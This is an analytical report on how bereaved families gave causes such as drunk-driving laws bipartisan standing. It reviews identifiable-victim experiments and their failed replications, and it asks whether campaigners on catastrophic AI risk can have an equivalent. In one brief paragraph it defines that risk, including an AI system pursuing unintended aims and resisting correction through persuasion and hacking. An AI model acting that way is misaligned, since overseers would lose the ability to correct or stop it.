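# Named victims and future harm: what bipartisan movements gained from bereaved families, and whether AI catastrophe can have an equivalent

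## The argument and the distinction it rests on

A victim-led movement is a political campaign whose main public messengers are injured people or bereaved relatives. Several in the United States have won support from both Republicans and Democrats. Parents whose children had died in drunk-driving crashes campaigned for tougher laws from 1980, families and towns that had lost people to opioids pressed for treatment and for action against drug companies, and parents whose children came to harm online have lobbied for legal duties on the platforms. A common explanation for their bipartisan support is that a politician of either party who attacks a grieving mother looks cruel, so few do it, and the cause doesn't become a partisan issue. The Communication Initiative, a network for specialists in communication and development, gives a version of this explanation in its summary of a study of Mothers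 Against Drunk Driving (MADD). It says that few kinds of victim inspire as much sympathy as the grieving mother, and that MADD built its success partly on that sympathy.

People who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have no such mother to put forward. *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), an analysis by the protest research group Social Change Lab in Waging Nonviolence, reports that in mid-2025 the risks felt abstract or distant and few stories had a person at the centre. Nor had there been a focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear power. The article does name a victim of existing AI, Robert Williams, a Black man from Detroit who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Activists rallied around his case. But the feared catastrophe has no victims yet,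 and it is far from obvious that Williams, or anyone else harmed by today's systems, can represent the people it would harm.

The historical part of the argument has three claims. Named victims move people in a way that numbers do not. The injured and the bereaved also gain standing, a recognised right to speak on an issue because they have suffered from it. That standing deterred attacks from both parties and so held the coalition together. The predictive part is that campaigners on AI catastrophe must do without all of this, because no such catastrophe has happened. Any one of these claims could be false while the others are true, and the first depends on a distinction that is easy to get slightly wrong.

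### Identified and statistical victims

The economist Thomas Schelling (1968) distinguished an individual life from a statistical one in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, where he considered how a government should value programmes that prevent deaths. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) quote his illustration in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*. When a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, strangers flood the post office with small change to pay for it. But if people hear that Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing a barely perceptible rise in preventable deaths, Schelling wrote, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks."

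Schelling had a practical purpose. He thought the worth of a human life too "awesome" a question for economists, and *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf 2013) describes how he avoided it by asking instead what a small reduction in the risk of death is worth to the people who face it. On that view, statistical victims can in a sense speak for themselves, because everyone exposed to a hazard has a say about their own small share of it. But they all have an equal claim to be heard, while a bereaved parent has a stronger one.

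Banzhaf explains the arithmetic with cleaner air in a city of one million people; a somewhat larger risk gives rounder numbers. Suppose a hazard gives each of the 1,000,000 residents a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. The expected number of deaths is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10.

Each resident has a 99.999% chance of escaping, and nobody can say in January which ten families will be bereaved by December. If the deaths are independent, roughly as road deaths are, the toll will be between 4 and 16 in about 96% of years, and the chance of a year with no deaths is about 1 in 22,000. The ten are statistical victims in January, but by December they are identified victims, with photographs and grieving parents who can go to the legislature on behalf of next year's ten.

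A single event could pose the same risk to every resident if it had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening this year and would kill everyone in the city. The expected toll would still be ten. But in 99,999 years out of 100,000 nobody would die, so no parent would have a death to testify about, and if the event did happen, no parent would survive to testify. An extinction would likewise leave no witnesses, whereas drunk driving produces them steadily. The two kinds of hazard therefore have almost nothing in common politically, although an analyst who counts only expected deaths would treat them alike.

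A victim can be identified without a name or a face. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, use a very weak form of identification, in which all that matters is whether the victim has already been determined. A family that a charity has picked from its waiting list counts as identified even if donors never learn which family it was, but a family that the charity will pick next week does not. An identified victim is a particular person already known to be harmed or in danger, while a statistical victim is someone who will come to harm according to a risk estimate but whom nobody can yet pick out. The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to help identified victims more than statistical ones. The donation experiments bear on how large the effect is and whether it holds up under careful testing.

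In real cases, this difference comes with others. Jenni and Loewenstein describe a victim like Schelling's girl as vivid, because the news shows her face and her parents. Her death is also close to certain unless someone acts, whereas a statistical death is only probable. She is also the entire group in danger, and that affects how people judge the number of deaths. For example, 120 deaths seem tolerable among the millions who will fly this year but not among the 120 people aboard one aircraft. Finally, people judge her case after something has gone wrong, when they can ask who was to blame. Blame may matter more than vividness to a political campaign, because it gives a legislature someone to legislate against.

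### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or extinction. People might use a capable system to make weapons they could not have made alone. Or a system might pursue aims its developers never intended, and be so good at planning, persuasion and hacking that nobody could stop or correct it. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, has said publicly that he worries about the end of humanity, while other researchers think extinction is so remote that talking about it draws attention away from harms already happening. Researchers can calculate a death rate for drunk driving from traffic records, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Any estimate of the probability is therefore a judgement, and the people such an event would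 kill are "statistical victims" only in a loose sense.

### Sympathy, standing and damaged places

The explanation based on victims treats three things as one: sympathy for a victim, the authority of a victim or relative who speaks, and visible damage to a place. They are hard to tell apart because they often occur together, but they work differently and require different evidence.

Sympathy doesn't require a speaker, because the public only has to hear about the victim, who may be dead. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that keep the need, the cost and the request the same and change only whether the victim is identified. The classic experiments ask people to help the victim they have just read about, as donors could help Schelling's girl. A law named after a dead child cannot help her, so its supporters must hope that sympathy for her will extend to the statistical victims it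 protects. To support the political claim, an experiment would have to show that an identified victim in the past raises support for protecting unidentified people in the future among voters of both parties.

A messenger is the person who publicly makes a campaign's case, as distinct from the case itself. If a parent and a lobbyist make the same argument in the same words at a hearing, and the parent gets a better reception, the argument is not the reason. The Christian Science Monitor's *Voices of Newtown* quotes two Politico journalists who watched relatives of people killed in the school shooting at Newtown, Connecticut, lobby the Senate. They observed that senators responded to the relatives "as bereaved parents, not advocates," although professional lobbyists were helping the families gain access and polish their presentations.

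That protection has limits. For *Finding Meaning in Politics* (2024), Regina Bateson followed Families for Safe Streets, a New York group made up mostly of relatives of people killed by drivers. Officials, political operatives and activists repeatedly told her that victims have a moral authority no one can deny, but her fieldwork includes people denying it. At a community meeting after a bus killed a young woman named Ella Bandes, police officers talked in front of her parents about pedestrians who wear headphones and look at their phones. Her parents said she had not been on her phone. In Albany, a legislator listened to a delegation but would not back the lower speed limit it wanted. The claim that "neither party can attack them" is therefore too strong. The defensible claim is that attacking victims, or ignoring them in public, is more politically damaging than attacking an expert or a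 lobbyist. Testing it requires comparing how people respond to the same case from different speakers, or how the same opponents treat each kind of speaker.

Both sides of a debate can also claim standing. Bourdon (2022), in *Some activists lean on 'motherhood' for authority in gun law debates*, compared Shannon Watts, who founded a group for stricter gun laws, with Dana Loesch, a former spokesperson for the National Rifle Association. Both claimed authority as mothers but reached opposite conclusions. Their standing came from motherhood, not bereavement, and standing that comes from loss may be harder to match, though opponents can try if they also have a grieving parent on their side.

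Visible damage to a place can move its legislators to act even without sympathy for strangers or a gifted speaker. When a hazard kills many people in a county, the county's representative hears about it from voters, and if it strikes Republican and Democratic districts alike, both parties have members with a local reason to act. One could test this by comparing legislators of the same party from badly hit and lightly hit districts, to see whether those from the badly hit ones acted earlier or supported stronger measures. Testimony from parents could not settle whether local damage moved legislators, because badly hit districts also have more bereaved parents.

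### What "bipartisan" means

In this report, a bipartisan cause is one that has the support of large shares of both parties' legislators and voters over several years. Campaigners often use the word for less. For example, one commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a post about AI governance on the forum LessWrong, recalls advising AI safety advocates to endorse only bills with co-sponsors from both parties. That is sensible tactical advice, but two legislators can sponsor a bill that the rest of their colleagues ignore. Even a bill's passage is weak evidence that its cause is bipartisan. In 2022 Congress passed a gun law called the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which by Bourdon's account appealed to "a significant handful" of Republicans, but it did not make gun control a bipartisan cause.

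Votes, public opinion and durability need to be checked separately because a movement can succeed on one and fail on another. Polls may find majorities in both parties for a measure that no committee ever takes up, because the issue has low salience, meaning that voters have a view but rank it low among their concerns. Legislators may pass a bill almost unanimously because it requires nothing of anyone. A coalition may hold for the vote and break up five years later over money or enforcement. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* separates such measures in judging that partisanship made environmental laws harder to pass and executive action less steady, without making the movement more popular.

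Of these, durability is the hardest to explain by victims. People listen most to bereaved families soon after the death, but the claim is that victims *kept* causes bipartisan for years afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the harm that prompts a regulation from the organised public that keeps it in place, and argues that people study the first too much and the second too little. It also warns that once AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other party will turn against it.

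### Rival explanations

The successful causes shared other features that could explain their record regardless of who spoke for them, including an unsympathetic opponent. Few people will defend a driver with several drunk-driving convictions, and a company that profited from addictive pills has few loyal supporters in either party. If the choice of opponent explains the record, bereaved families should do much worse against a group that many voters admire or belong to, however moving their testimony. Industry opposition alone is not enough to test this. Bateson points out that campaigns over unsafe products and aviation have faced such opposition and still avoided deep partisan divides.

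Some bereaved families' movements may also have won bipartisan support because neither party's base had to give up much. Lerner (2019), in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, credits an alliance of liberal activists and anti-drug conservatives, who together overrode a libertarian attitude to drinking and driving. Each side could join for reasons it already had. Bateson's comparison of bereaved relatives fits this explanation well. Relatives of people who died from drug overdoses, in plane crashes or under falling furniture lobby on issues that the parties have not made their own. Relatives of people killed by gun violence or by police enter an existing dispute, against well-funded and influential opponents. The grief is presumably much the same in both groups, so grief alone cannot explain why their politics differ. Anyone who reasons only from drunk driving, opioids and children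 therefore has a selection problem, because the parties had room to agree on those causes.

The remaining rival explanation is that the remedy was simple. Ross's *The rise and fall of drunk driving as a social problem* treats the events of the early 1980s as a change in how Americans interpreted the problem, without a matching change in the underlying facts and statistics. It focuses on the consensus that formed about the problem's cause and the right countermeasures. A legislator can immediately agree to a remedy that fits in a sentence, such as a lower alcohol limit for drivers. If simplicity explains the support, that support should weaken once the remedy becomes complicated or expensive, even if the victims remain as sympathetic as before. The explanations overlap, because victims' organisations helped form the consensus Ross describes, and a grieving parent with one clear demand may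 help make a remedy look simple.

These rival explanations imply different advice for campaigners against catastrophic AI risk. If earlier movements succeeded mainly because of their victims, these campaigners lack something they cannot honestly manufacture. If the opponent, the cost and the remedy mattered more, a bereaved parent would help the campaigners less than they suppose, and they would do better to look for a demand that neither party's voters have reason to resent.

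## What experiments show about named victims

Psychologists have been testing the identifiable victim effect since the 1990s. Most of the early experiments used small groups of students and passers-by, and they usually found that an identified victim received more help, sometimes twice as much. Since 2018, researchers who repeated or adapted the best-known experiments with much larger samples have found little or no difference. These later results weaken the idea that sympathy for a named person explains why some causes won bipartisan support, but they have less bearing on the idea that bereaved people are hard to attack.

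### Candidate causes

In 1997 Jenni and Loewenstein ran what was, to their knowledge, the first systematic study of the effect. A girl like Schelling's differs from a statistical victim in several ways at once, so they wrote pairs of scenarios that differed in only one. Of their 127 participants, who were students and shoppers, 86 rated how important it was to eliminate each risk compared with the other risks a government faces. The other 41 saw both scenarios in a pair together and said which mattered more.

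The share of the group saved made the clearest difference. One road safety programme would save 25 of the 50,000 people who die on American roads each year, and another would save all 25 who die at a single interchange. Of the raters, 51% scored the interchange programme higher and only 15% scored it lower. People who saw the two programmes side by side also preferred the interchange programme, so they were apparently willing to defend that preference.

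The experiments gave little support to the other candidate explanations. Raters cared no more about a young secretary who had crashed on the way to see her parents than about an unnamed "person" in the same crash. They rated ten certain deaths as more important than ten expected ones, but this preference disappeared when people compared the two cases directly. They also thought it slightly more important to stop someone from being poisoned than to treat someone already exposed, the opposite of what we would expect if blame after the event caused the effect.

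A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, had a similar result. Participants imagined being a hospital administrator who had turned down an expensive measure with a 0.1% chance of saving a life, after which a child died. They felt more responsible if they had refused treatment to a child already in the hospital than if they had refused a screening programme for the whole community. When Jenni and Loewenstein varied the possible causes of this effect separately, only the share of the at-risk group that could be saved came close to statistical significance, and a photograph of the victim did not strengthen the effect.

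Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that "percentage of reference group saved effect" might be a more accurate name. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, published the same year, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) similarly found that people judged an intervention that saved a fixed number of lives to be less beneficial when more lives were at risk. Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledged a simpler explanation for the interchange result. A programme that ends all deaths at one place may just sound more effective, or more believable, than one that slightly reduces a national total.

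### Donations to one victim, to many and to statistics

Small and Loewenstein doubted that the share saved fully explained why people give more to identified victims. In their laboratory experiment, students received $10 in tokens, and half then lost theirs in a card draw. Each student who had kept the money could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just after. Nobody learned who the loser was. Students who drew the number before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it after gave $2.12, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

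This is a large effect for such a small change, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers assigned the 76 students to conditions by session, in groups of up to ten, but analysed the results as if they had assigned each student separately. Anything unusual about one session could have affected several students' results at once.

In a larger field experiment, they paid 234 people in Pittsburgh $5 to complete an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for money towards a house for a poor family. The average gift was $2.93 if the letter said the charity had already chosen the family and $2.33 if it said the charity would choose later, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the first group 69.5% gave something, compared with 56.9% in the second.

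In *Sympathy and callousness* (2006), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic used the kind of appeal that charities send. They paid 159 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each in one-dollar bills and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. One letter listed facts about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. Another had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and a promise that the money would go to her. A third combined the two.

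Participants gave an average of $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the statistics and $1.43 after reading both. Adding the statistics removed most of Rokia's advantage. Small and colleagues proposed that her story arouses immediate sympathy, which calculation then reduces, while statistics arouse little sympathy to begin with.

Two of their other experiments fit this account. In one, they taught half of 121 people about the identifiable victim effect before asking for a donation. People who didn't get the lesson gave $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims. Those who did gave $1.36 and $1.26, so the lesson reduced gifts to Rokia and hardly changed gifts to the statistical victims. In the other experiment, with 165 people, those who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than those who had just described their feelings, while gifts to statistical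 victims hardly differed.

The direct evidence for sympathy was weaker. Small and colleagues asked the people in the lesson experiment how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, and the answers did not differ significantly between the appeal about Rokia and the statistical one.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether identification works for a group. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, who would die unless a hospital raised 1.5 million shekels for a drug. The sum was the same in both cases, and the money would save either all eight or none, which kept the share saved constant. The students said how much they would give. The averages, in shekels, were:

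| What the students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Identifying the victims seemed to raise donations for a single child but not for a group. Eight photographed children attracted only half as much money as one. But the figures are noisy, with only about 30 students in each condition. For example, learning the single child's age almost halved the amount, and it is hard to think of a good reason why it should.

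In a follow-up with 112 students, a single identified child made people more worried, upset and sad than a single unidentified child did, with average ratings of 5.3 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale. The average for a group of eight children was 4.4, whether or not they were identified. Ratings of sympathy and compassion did not differ significantly, which suggests that the donors' own distress mattered more than their compassion for the child. Kogut and Ritov then repeated the comparison between one child and eight with 78 students and real money. The students gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight identified children. Every child in this experiment had a name and a photograph, so it is evidence about the number of victims but not about the effect of identifying them.

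### What the mechanisms predict for a harm to everyone

These explanations make different predictions about a harm that would strike everyone. A disease certain to kill 80 million people has the same expected toll as a technology with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, just as the two hazards to the city of one million had equal expected tolls. But the disease would kill 1% of humanity, while the technology would kill nobody or everybody.

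If people respond to the share of a group that can be saved, the technology could be the more alarming of the two, because its victims are the whole of the relevant group, like the passengers on a crashing aircraft. On this account, a large death toll feels small because the population around it is even larger, so the scale of extinction wouldn't make it less alarming. But people might instead treat it as a 1% risk spread over the population, as they do other statistical risks. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that one can choose a reference group of almost any size for almost any hazard. Campaigners and their opponents would therefore both have some freedom in how they present the risk.

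If people instead give extra weight to deaths that will definitely happen unless someone acts, they will worry more about the disease. Jenni and Loewenstein connect this with a general preference for gambling over a sure loss. Most people would rather take an even chance of losing $100 than lose $50 for certain. The same preference could make a small chance of disaster seem better than a definite number of deaths.

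Once the disease has identifiable patients, it also evokes more sympathy and distress than an extinction risk, which threatens eight billion people, with no particular person to rescue. If Kogut and Ritov were right about groups, naming some of those people would not help much.

Small and Loewenstein's result is harder to apply to extinction. The victims are in one sense already known, because extinction would kill everyone, but it is uncertain whether there will be any victims at all. In Small and Loewenstein's experiments, it was always certain that someone would be a victim. The donors in the donation experiments were also never among the victims. A person who hears about a risk to everyone has a reason to care that doesn't depend on sympathy for a stranger, and gifts to Rokia don't measure how strong that reason is.

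### Larger samples, smaller effects

All of this assumes that the effects are real. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis combined 41 effects and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered. At that size, identification would account for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in giving. Individual gifts in the Rokia experiments typically differed from the average by about $2, so an effect this small would raise the average gift by roughly 20 cents. The observed difference between average gifts for Rokia and average gifts in response to statistics was $1.24. The average correlation was .10 in studies that identified a single victim and slightly negative in studies that identified a group.

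Even 20 cents may be an overestimate. With about 53 people in each group, as in the Rokia experiment with three letters, a difference between two groups has to reach about 75 cents to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 20 cents, most experiments of that size would find no significant difference. The few that found one would overstate it almost fourfold, and journals would be more likely to publish them. Because of this publication bias, an average of published results would tend to be too high.

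Lee and Feeley checked a plot of their results for signs of missing studies and saw no serious asymmetry. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) re-analysed the data with statistical models that correct for publication bias. It found moderate evidence of bias and a corrected estimate of r = .002. The data were about 15 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. In a signed peer review, Feldman also notes that the largest studies in the collection found effects close to zero. One of them had 12,802 participants and found a correlation of .004.

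Maier and colleagues also ran their own version of the Rokia experiments and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed and reports that identification explained an estimated 0% of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.3%. In Small and colleagues' experiment with the lesson, it explained 6%. The replication's interval excludes any effect close to the original but just includes Lee and Feeley's average, a correlation of .05, which explains about 0.25% of the variation.

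Majumder and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect*, repeated Kogut and Ritov's 112-student experiment with 2,003 Americans, keeping 1,835 after exclusions. Participants read about one sick child or eight, with or without names and photographs, and said how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Neither the number of children nor whether they were identified detectably changed the amounts or participants' distress. Like Maier and colleagues, they had enough people to detect an effect of the original size but could have missed a very small one, since reliably detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation takes roughly 1,570 people in each group.

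Majumder and colleagues did find one difference. In some versions the text described the children as American or Russian, and participants offered less to the Russian children, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People can also infer a victim's group from a name and a face, and may give less as a result. For a cause that needs both parties, this may matter more than any general benefit from identifying victims, because a victim whom one party's voters see as an outsider could divide the parties. But this is a guess, since the researchers varied nationality, not party.

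Feldman worked on both replications, so they are less independent than replications by two separate teams would be. In *The elusive power of the individual victim*, Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) had already reached a similar result in a different way. They pointed out that Small and colleagues' letters differed in more than whether they identified a victim. Rokia's letter had a photograph, told a story about a child and explained how a gift would help her. The other letter listed facts about whole populations, adults included, with no picture and no explanation of what a gift would do.

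Hart and colleagues wrote more evenly matched appeals from an invented charity for women in poverty. In their first study, 924 Americans read about one named woman, five named women, millions of women, or one woman together with the millions. In the second, 1,085 people read either a story about one woman or statistics about many, with a photograph, a map or no picture. Hart and colleagues found no significant difference between the individual and group appeals in either study.

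### Objections to the replications

Hypothetical donations can't be the main reason Majumder and colleagues found no effect, because the Kogut and Ritov experiment they repeated had also used hypothetical donations and had found one. Defenders of the effect can still argue that pretend money is a poor test. Small and colleagues' participants had five real dollar bills in their hands, and Lee and Feeley's average was a little higher, at .08, for studies of actual gifts.

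The $5 limit is a better objection. The average answer was about $3, and more than a third of those who read about identified American children offered the full amount, which left little room for a more moving appeal to raise the average. Hart and colleagues avoided this problem by telling participants they might win $50 and asking how much of it they would donate. The average pledge in their first study was under $13, so there was plenty of room for an increase, but a single victim still made no difference.

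Online participants may also pay less attention than people a researcher approaches in person. Hart and colleagues dropped 230 of the 1,154 people they recruited for their first study for failing attention checks. However, Majumder and colleagues got much the same results with and without their exclusions, and argue that online samples usually give similar answers to representative ones. They concede that Israeli students might respond differently from American adults, and that slightly distorting the original photographs might have mattered. But an effect that depends on one set of photographs or one university's students would be of little use to a political campaign.

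A photograph of one hungry child may also have worked better before so many charities used the approach, and no replication with the same materials can rule that out. People who take many online surveys may have seen such appeals before, and so has anyone who receives charity mail. According to Hart and colleagues, the early findings encouraged charities to build their fundraising around individual stories. If familiarity has weakened the effect, the original findings could have been correct at the time, but that would not help a campaigner now.

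Identifying a victim probably doesn't have a large general effect on donations. It may still have a small effect when people are asked to give real money to a single child shown in a photograph.

### Donors and legislators

Even if every replication had succeeded, the political claim would need other evidence. Hart and colleagues review earlier research in which a focus on one victim reduced support for public measures. Iyengar found that Americans were more supportive of welfare when they read about poverty in general than when they read about one poor person, and Hart found more support for climate policy after a story about many threatened polar bears than after a story about one. A story about one person can lead readers to hold that person responsible for their situation. Hart and colleagues expected a focus on one victim to reduce support for three possible bills on aid to single mothers,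 but the number of victims made no significant difference there either.

Stories about one person may do more to direct anger. Small and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people punished an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an unidentified one, partly because they felt angrier. If that result is sound, a named culprit could be as useful to a campaign as a named victim. A campaign's opponents can also use stories about individuals. Jenni and Loewenstein recall that in the 1990s debate over life sentences for a third offence, supporters told the stories of people whom repeat offenders had attacked, while critics described harmless men who would die in prison.

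The larger difference between donating and legislating is that the experimenters deliberately removed social pressure. In the Rokia experiments, people gave in sealed envelopes to a girl who would never know what they had decided, so refusing had no social consequences. A legislator who opposes a bereaved mother does so on the record, perhaps with her in the room, and has to explain the vote to people who have seen her on television. Small and Loewenstein mention an experiment by Bohnet and Frey in which players shared more when they could see one another, even without speaking. That experiment is closer to a committee hearing than anything in the research on identified victims, but it too measured small sums among strangers. None of these experiments had a grieving parent appeal in person to someone who held power and could lose something by refusing.

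## How bereaved parents gained political standing: drunk driving

In the campaign against drunk driving, bereaved parents confronted officials in person, and MADD became their best-known organisation. Its early history shows, step by step, how a private loss led to political standing.

### From two crashes to 300 chapters

On 3 May 1980 a drunk driver hit 13-year-old Cari Lightner from behind and killed her as she walked with a friend in a bicycle lane on the way to a church carnival. According to EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*, the driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.20% and five previous convictions for drunk driving, and had just come out of jail over another hit-and-run.

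Six months earlier, a drunk driver had hit Cindi Lamb's pickup truck as she and her five-month-old daughter Laura were on their way to a grocery store in Frederick County, Maryland. The driver had drunk two pints of whiskey for breakfast, Lerner writes. Lamb went through the windscreen and broke more than 14 bones, as she recalled in WTOP's *MADD co-founder joins push to toughen Md. drunk driving laws* (2016). The crash left Laura quadriplegic, and she died at seven (six, according to MADD's *Cindi Lamb*).

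Harm on this scale does not produce a campaign by itself. Impaired drivers had injured two of Candy Lightner's other children before Cari's death, and no movement followed either crash. According to Georgia Highlands College, a drunk driver hurt Cari's twin sister, Serena, when she was a toddler, and six years later a driver on tranquillisers ran over their brother Travis, leaving him with permanent brain damage. Cari's death was a worse loss, but a police officer also told Lightner that the driver would probably never go to jail. Her anger at the courts, which *Lightner, Candy (1946—)* connects with her decision to start MADD, gave her something to ask a legislature for.

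Lightner then told the story in public. Lerner describes her first speech, at a traffic safety conference in 1980. She told the audience about a freckled girl of 13 and the driver with several convictions who had killed her, and said only at the end that the girl was her daughter. By her own account, the reporters ran out to call their photographers. The audience already knew about the victim, so the last sentence changed only what they knew about the speaker. This separates the effect of Lightner's standing from sympathy for the victim unusually clearly for a real event, although the story depends on her memory and the reporters may partly have been reacting to the surprise.

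MADD held its first national press conference in Washington on 2 October 1980, five months after Cari's death. Lightner later appeared on *60 Minutes* and *The Phil Donahue Show*. Lerner describes her as good at short quotable lines, debating opponents and crying seemingly at will. Low (2004), a dissertation on newspaper coverage of drunk driving, found that reporting increased significantly between 1981 and 1990. Reporters told Low that MADD's version of the story was very attractive and so more likely to get into the paper, but they adopted only some of its vocabulary.

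Through local chapters, state legislators who might have ignored a woman from Sacramento heard from their own constituents about nearby judges. The first chapters opened in California and Maryland within a year, according to EBSCO's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) begins*, and Lerner counts more than 300 by 1985, with 600,000 volunteers. The Communication Initiative's *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem*, a summary of a 1988 study by the sociologist Reinarman, describes how members supported bereaved families and sat in on trials to watch how judges treated drunk drivers. Helping families put the organisation in touch with new people who could testify, and watching trials gave it fresh local examples of lenient sentences.

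Officials responded quickly. Lightner pressed California's Democratic governor, Jerry Brown, for a state task force on drunk driving, a request that was easy to grant and that nobody was likely to oppose. By April 1983, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, campaigners had kept a candlelight vigil for eleven days in the lobby of the New York State Assembly, and state legislators had introduced almost 400 bills connected with drunk driving in a single year. The essay also reports that Ronald Reagan, a Republican president, was calling drunk drivers "killers," and that Congress, without waiting for the final report of his commission on the subject, had passed grants for states that adopted tougher punishments. *Candy Lightner*, a profile, says Reagan also appointed Lightner to a national commission. By this point politicians wanted the public to see them on the side of grieving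 mothers, not just to avoid a fight with them.

Before MADD, the journalist Doris Aiken founded Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID) in New York in 1978, after learning that a very drunk driver had killed two local teenagers. By Lerner's account, the teenagers were not her children, and MADD became the leading national organisation. That fits the idea that bereavement gives a founder extra authority, but Lightner was also unusually good on television, and MADD had a better campaign name because it began with "Mothers" rather than "Remove".

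### Ideal victims and ideal offenders

In *Ideal Victim* (1986), the criminologist Nils Christie explained why some people get sympathy and recognition as victims more easily than others. His example of an ideal victim is a little old lady walking home at midday after caring for her sick sister, when a big man hits her on the head and takes her purse to buy drugs. His opposite example is a young man hit by an acquaintance in a bar, who would probably get less sympathy even if his injuries were worse.

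The textbook chapter *Victims, victimization and victimology* summarizes Christie's account as six conditions. The victim is weak, is doing something ordinary or respectable, and is not to blame. The offender is a stranger and is plainly bad. The victim also has enough influence to be heard, but not enough to threaten powerful interests.

A girl on her way to a church carnival and a baby on a trip to the grocery store meet the first four conditions as well as the old lady does. So did many children whom drunk drivers killed in the 1960s and 1970s, but in those years, Lerner writes, police and prosecutors spoke of accidents and of people "in the wrong place at the wrong time." Those earlier cases failed the fifth condition, because most people did not think of the driver as bad. Among men aged 21 to 44, drunk driving was close to a rite of passage. As late as 1983, the New York Review essay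 argued that Americans tended to identify with the drunk driver, who was too often a friend, a neighbour or a relative. MADD therefore had to change the offender's reputation more than the victim's. It called drunk drivers violent killers, and a man with five convictions fitted that description far better than someone who had drunk four beers at a bowling alley.

The campaign's best-known victims were also unusual. The same essay, a review of Ross's book *Deterring the Drinking Driver*, reports that most of the drunk drivers who hurt anyone hurt themselves or their own passengers. It is difficult to imagine the parents of a dead drunk driver leading this movement. They grieve too, but political standing came from having lost someone blameless, which only some of the bereaved could claim.

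Christie's conditions describe how the public sees a victim. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, turn to the politician's side of the matter. They sort the groups that a policy affects by how much power they have and by whether their public image is good or bad:

| | Good image | Bad image |
|---|---|---|
| **Powerful** | "Advantaged": business, veterans, the elderly | "Contenders": the rich, big unions |
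| **Weak** | "Dependents": mothers, children | "Deviants": criminals, drug addicts |

An elected official considering a measure has to guess how the group it targets will react and whether everyone else will approve. Helping the advantaged is attractive because it pleases both. Punishing deviants is almost as attractive, since they cannot retaliate at the polls and other voters like to see them punished. Everyone approves of helping mothers and children, but they have little power, so Schneider and Ingram expect them to get less than their good image would suggest.

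On this theory, a movement of mothers that asked for money might have received mostly kind words. MADD instead asked legislators to punish drunk drivers, a group with a bad image and no lobby, which any legislator could do at little political risk. The theory also implies that a legislator who voted against the mothers would have appeared to side with drunk drivers and gained no organised support in return.

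It mattered that the targets were *drunk* drivers. Schneider and Ingram point out that drunk drivers had a bad public image, while motorists in general had no particular image. Ross called a similar division the field's "dominant paradigm". The reference entry *Drinking and Driving* explains this as the view that most drivers who drink stay within a safe level and a reckless minority causes the danger. A legislator who had wine with dinner and drove home could accept this view and vote for longer sentences without feeling that the law was aimed at him.

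However, Schneider and Ingram were writing after more than ten years of campaigning, so the drunk driver's bad image could be a result of the new laws as well as a cause of them. Robert Lieberman called their reasoning "circular" in his published exchange with them, *Social Construction (Continued)*. They replied that they wanted to understand how images shape policies, which then affect what citizens think. The placement of groups in the table was also hypothetical, and Kreitzer and Smith (2018) noted in *Reproducible and Replicable* that nearly 25 years later no one had systematically checked it.

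### Experience against facts

*Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (Kubin, Puryear and colleagues, 2021) provides the best experimental evidence on standing. In most of its 15 studies, Americans read about or met someone who disagreed with them on an issue such as gun control. That person supported their view with either facts or a relevant personal experience, usually a harmful one. Participants then rated how rational the person seemed and how much they respected that person. The table gives the respect ratings from five comparisons. The last column shows the difference, measured in standard deviations. The paper reports this figure for the first and third rows, and the others are calculated from its means.

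| What participants compared | People in the study | Experience | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of opponents on taxes, coal and guns | 177 | 4.90 | 4.46 (facts) | 0.38 |
| Real gun stories and real gun statistics | 1,565 | 4.71 | 4.28 (facts) | 0.30 |
| *New York Times* opinion pieces on guns | 425 | 5.43 | 4.61 (facts) | 0.54 |
| A Black woman's view on guns | 1,897 | 5.40 | 5.05 (facts) | 0.29 |
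| A layperson and a scientist on immigration | 1,412 | 4.64 | 4.46 (own research) | 0.12 |

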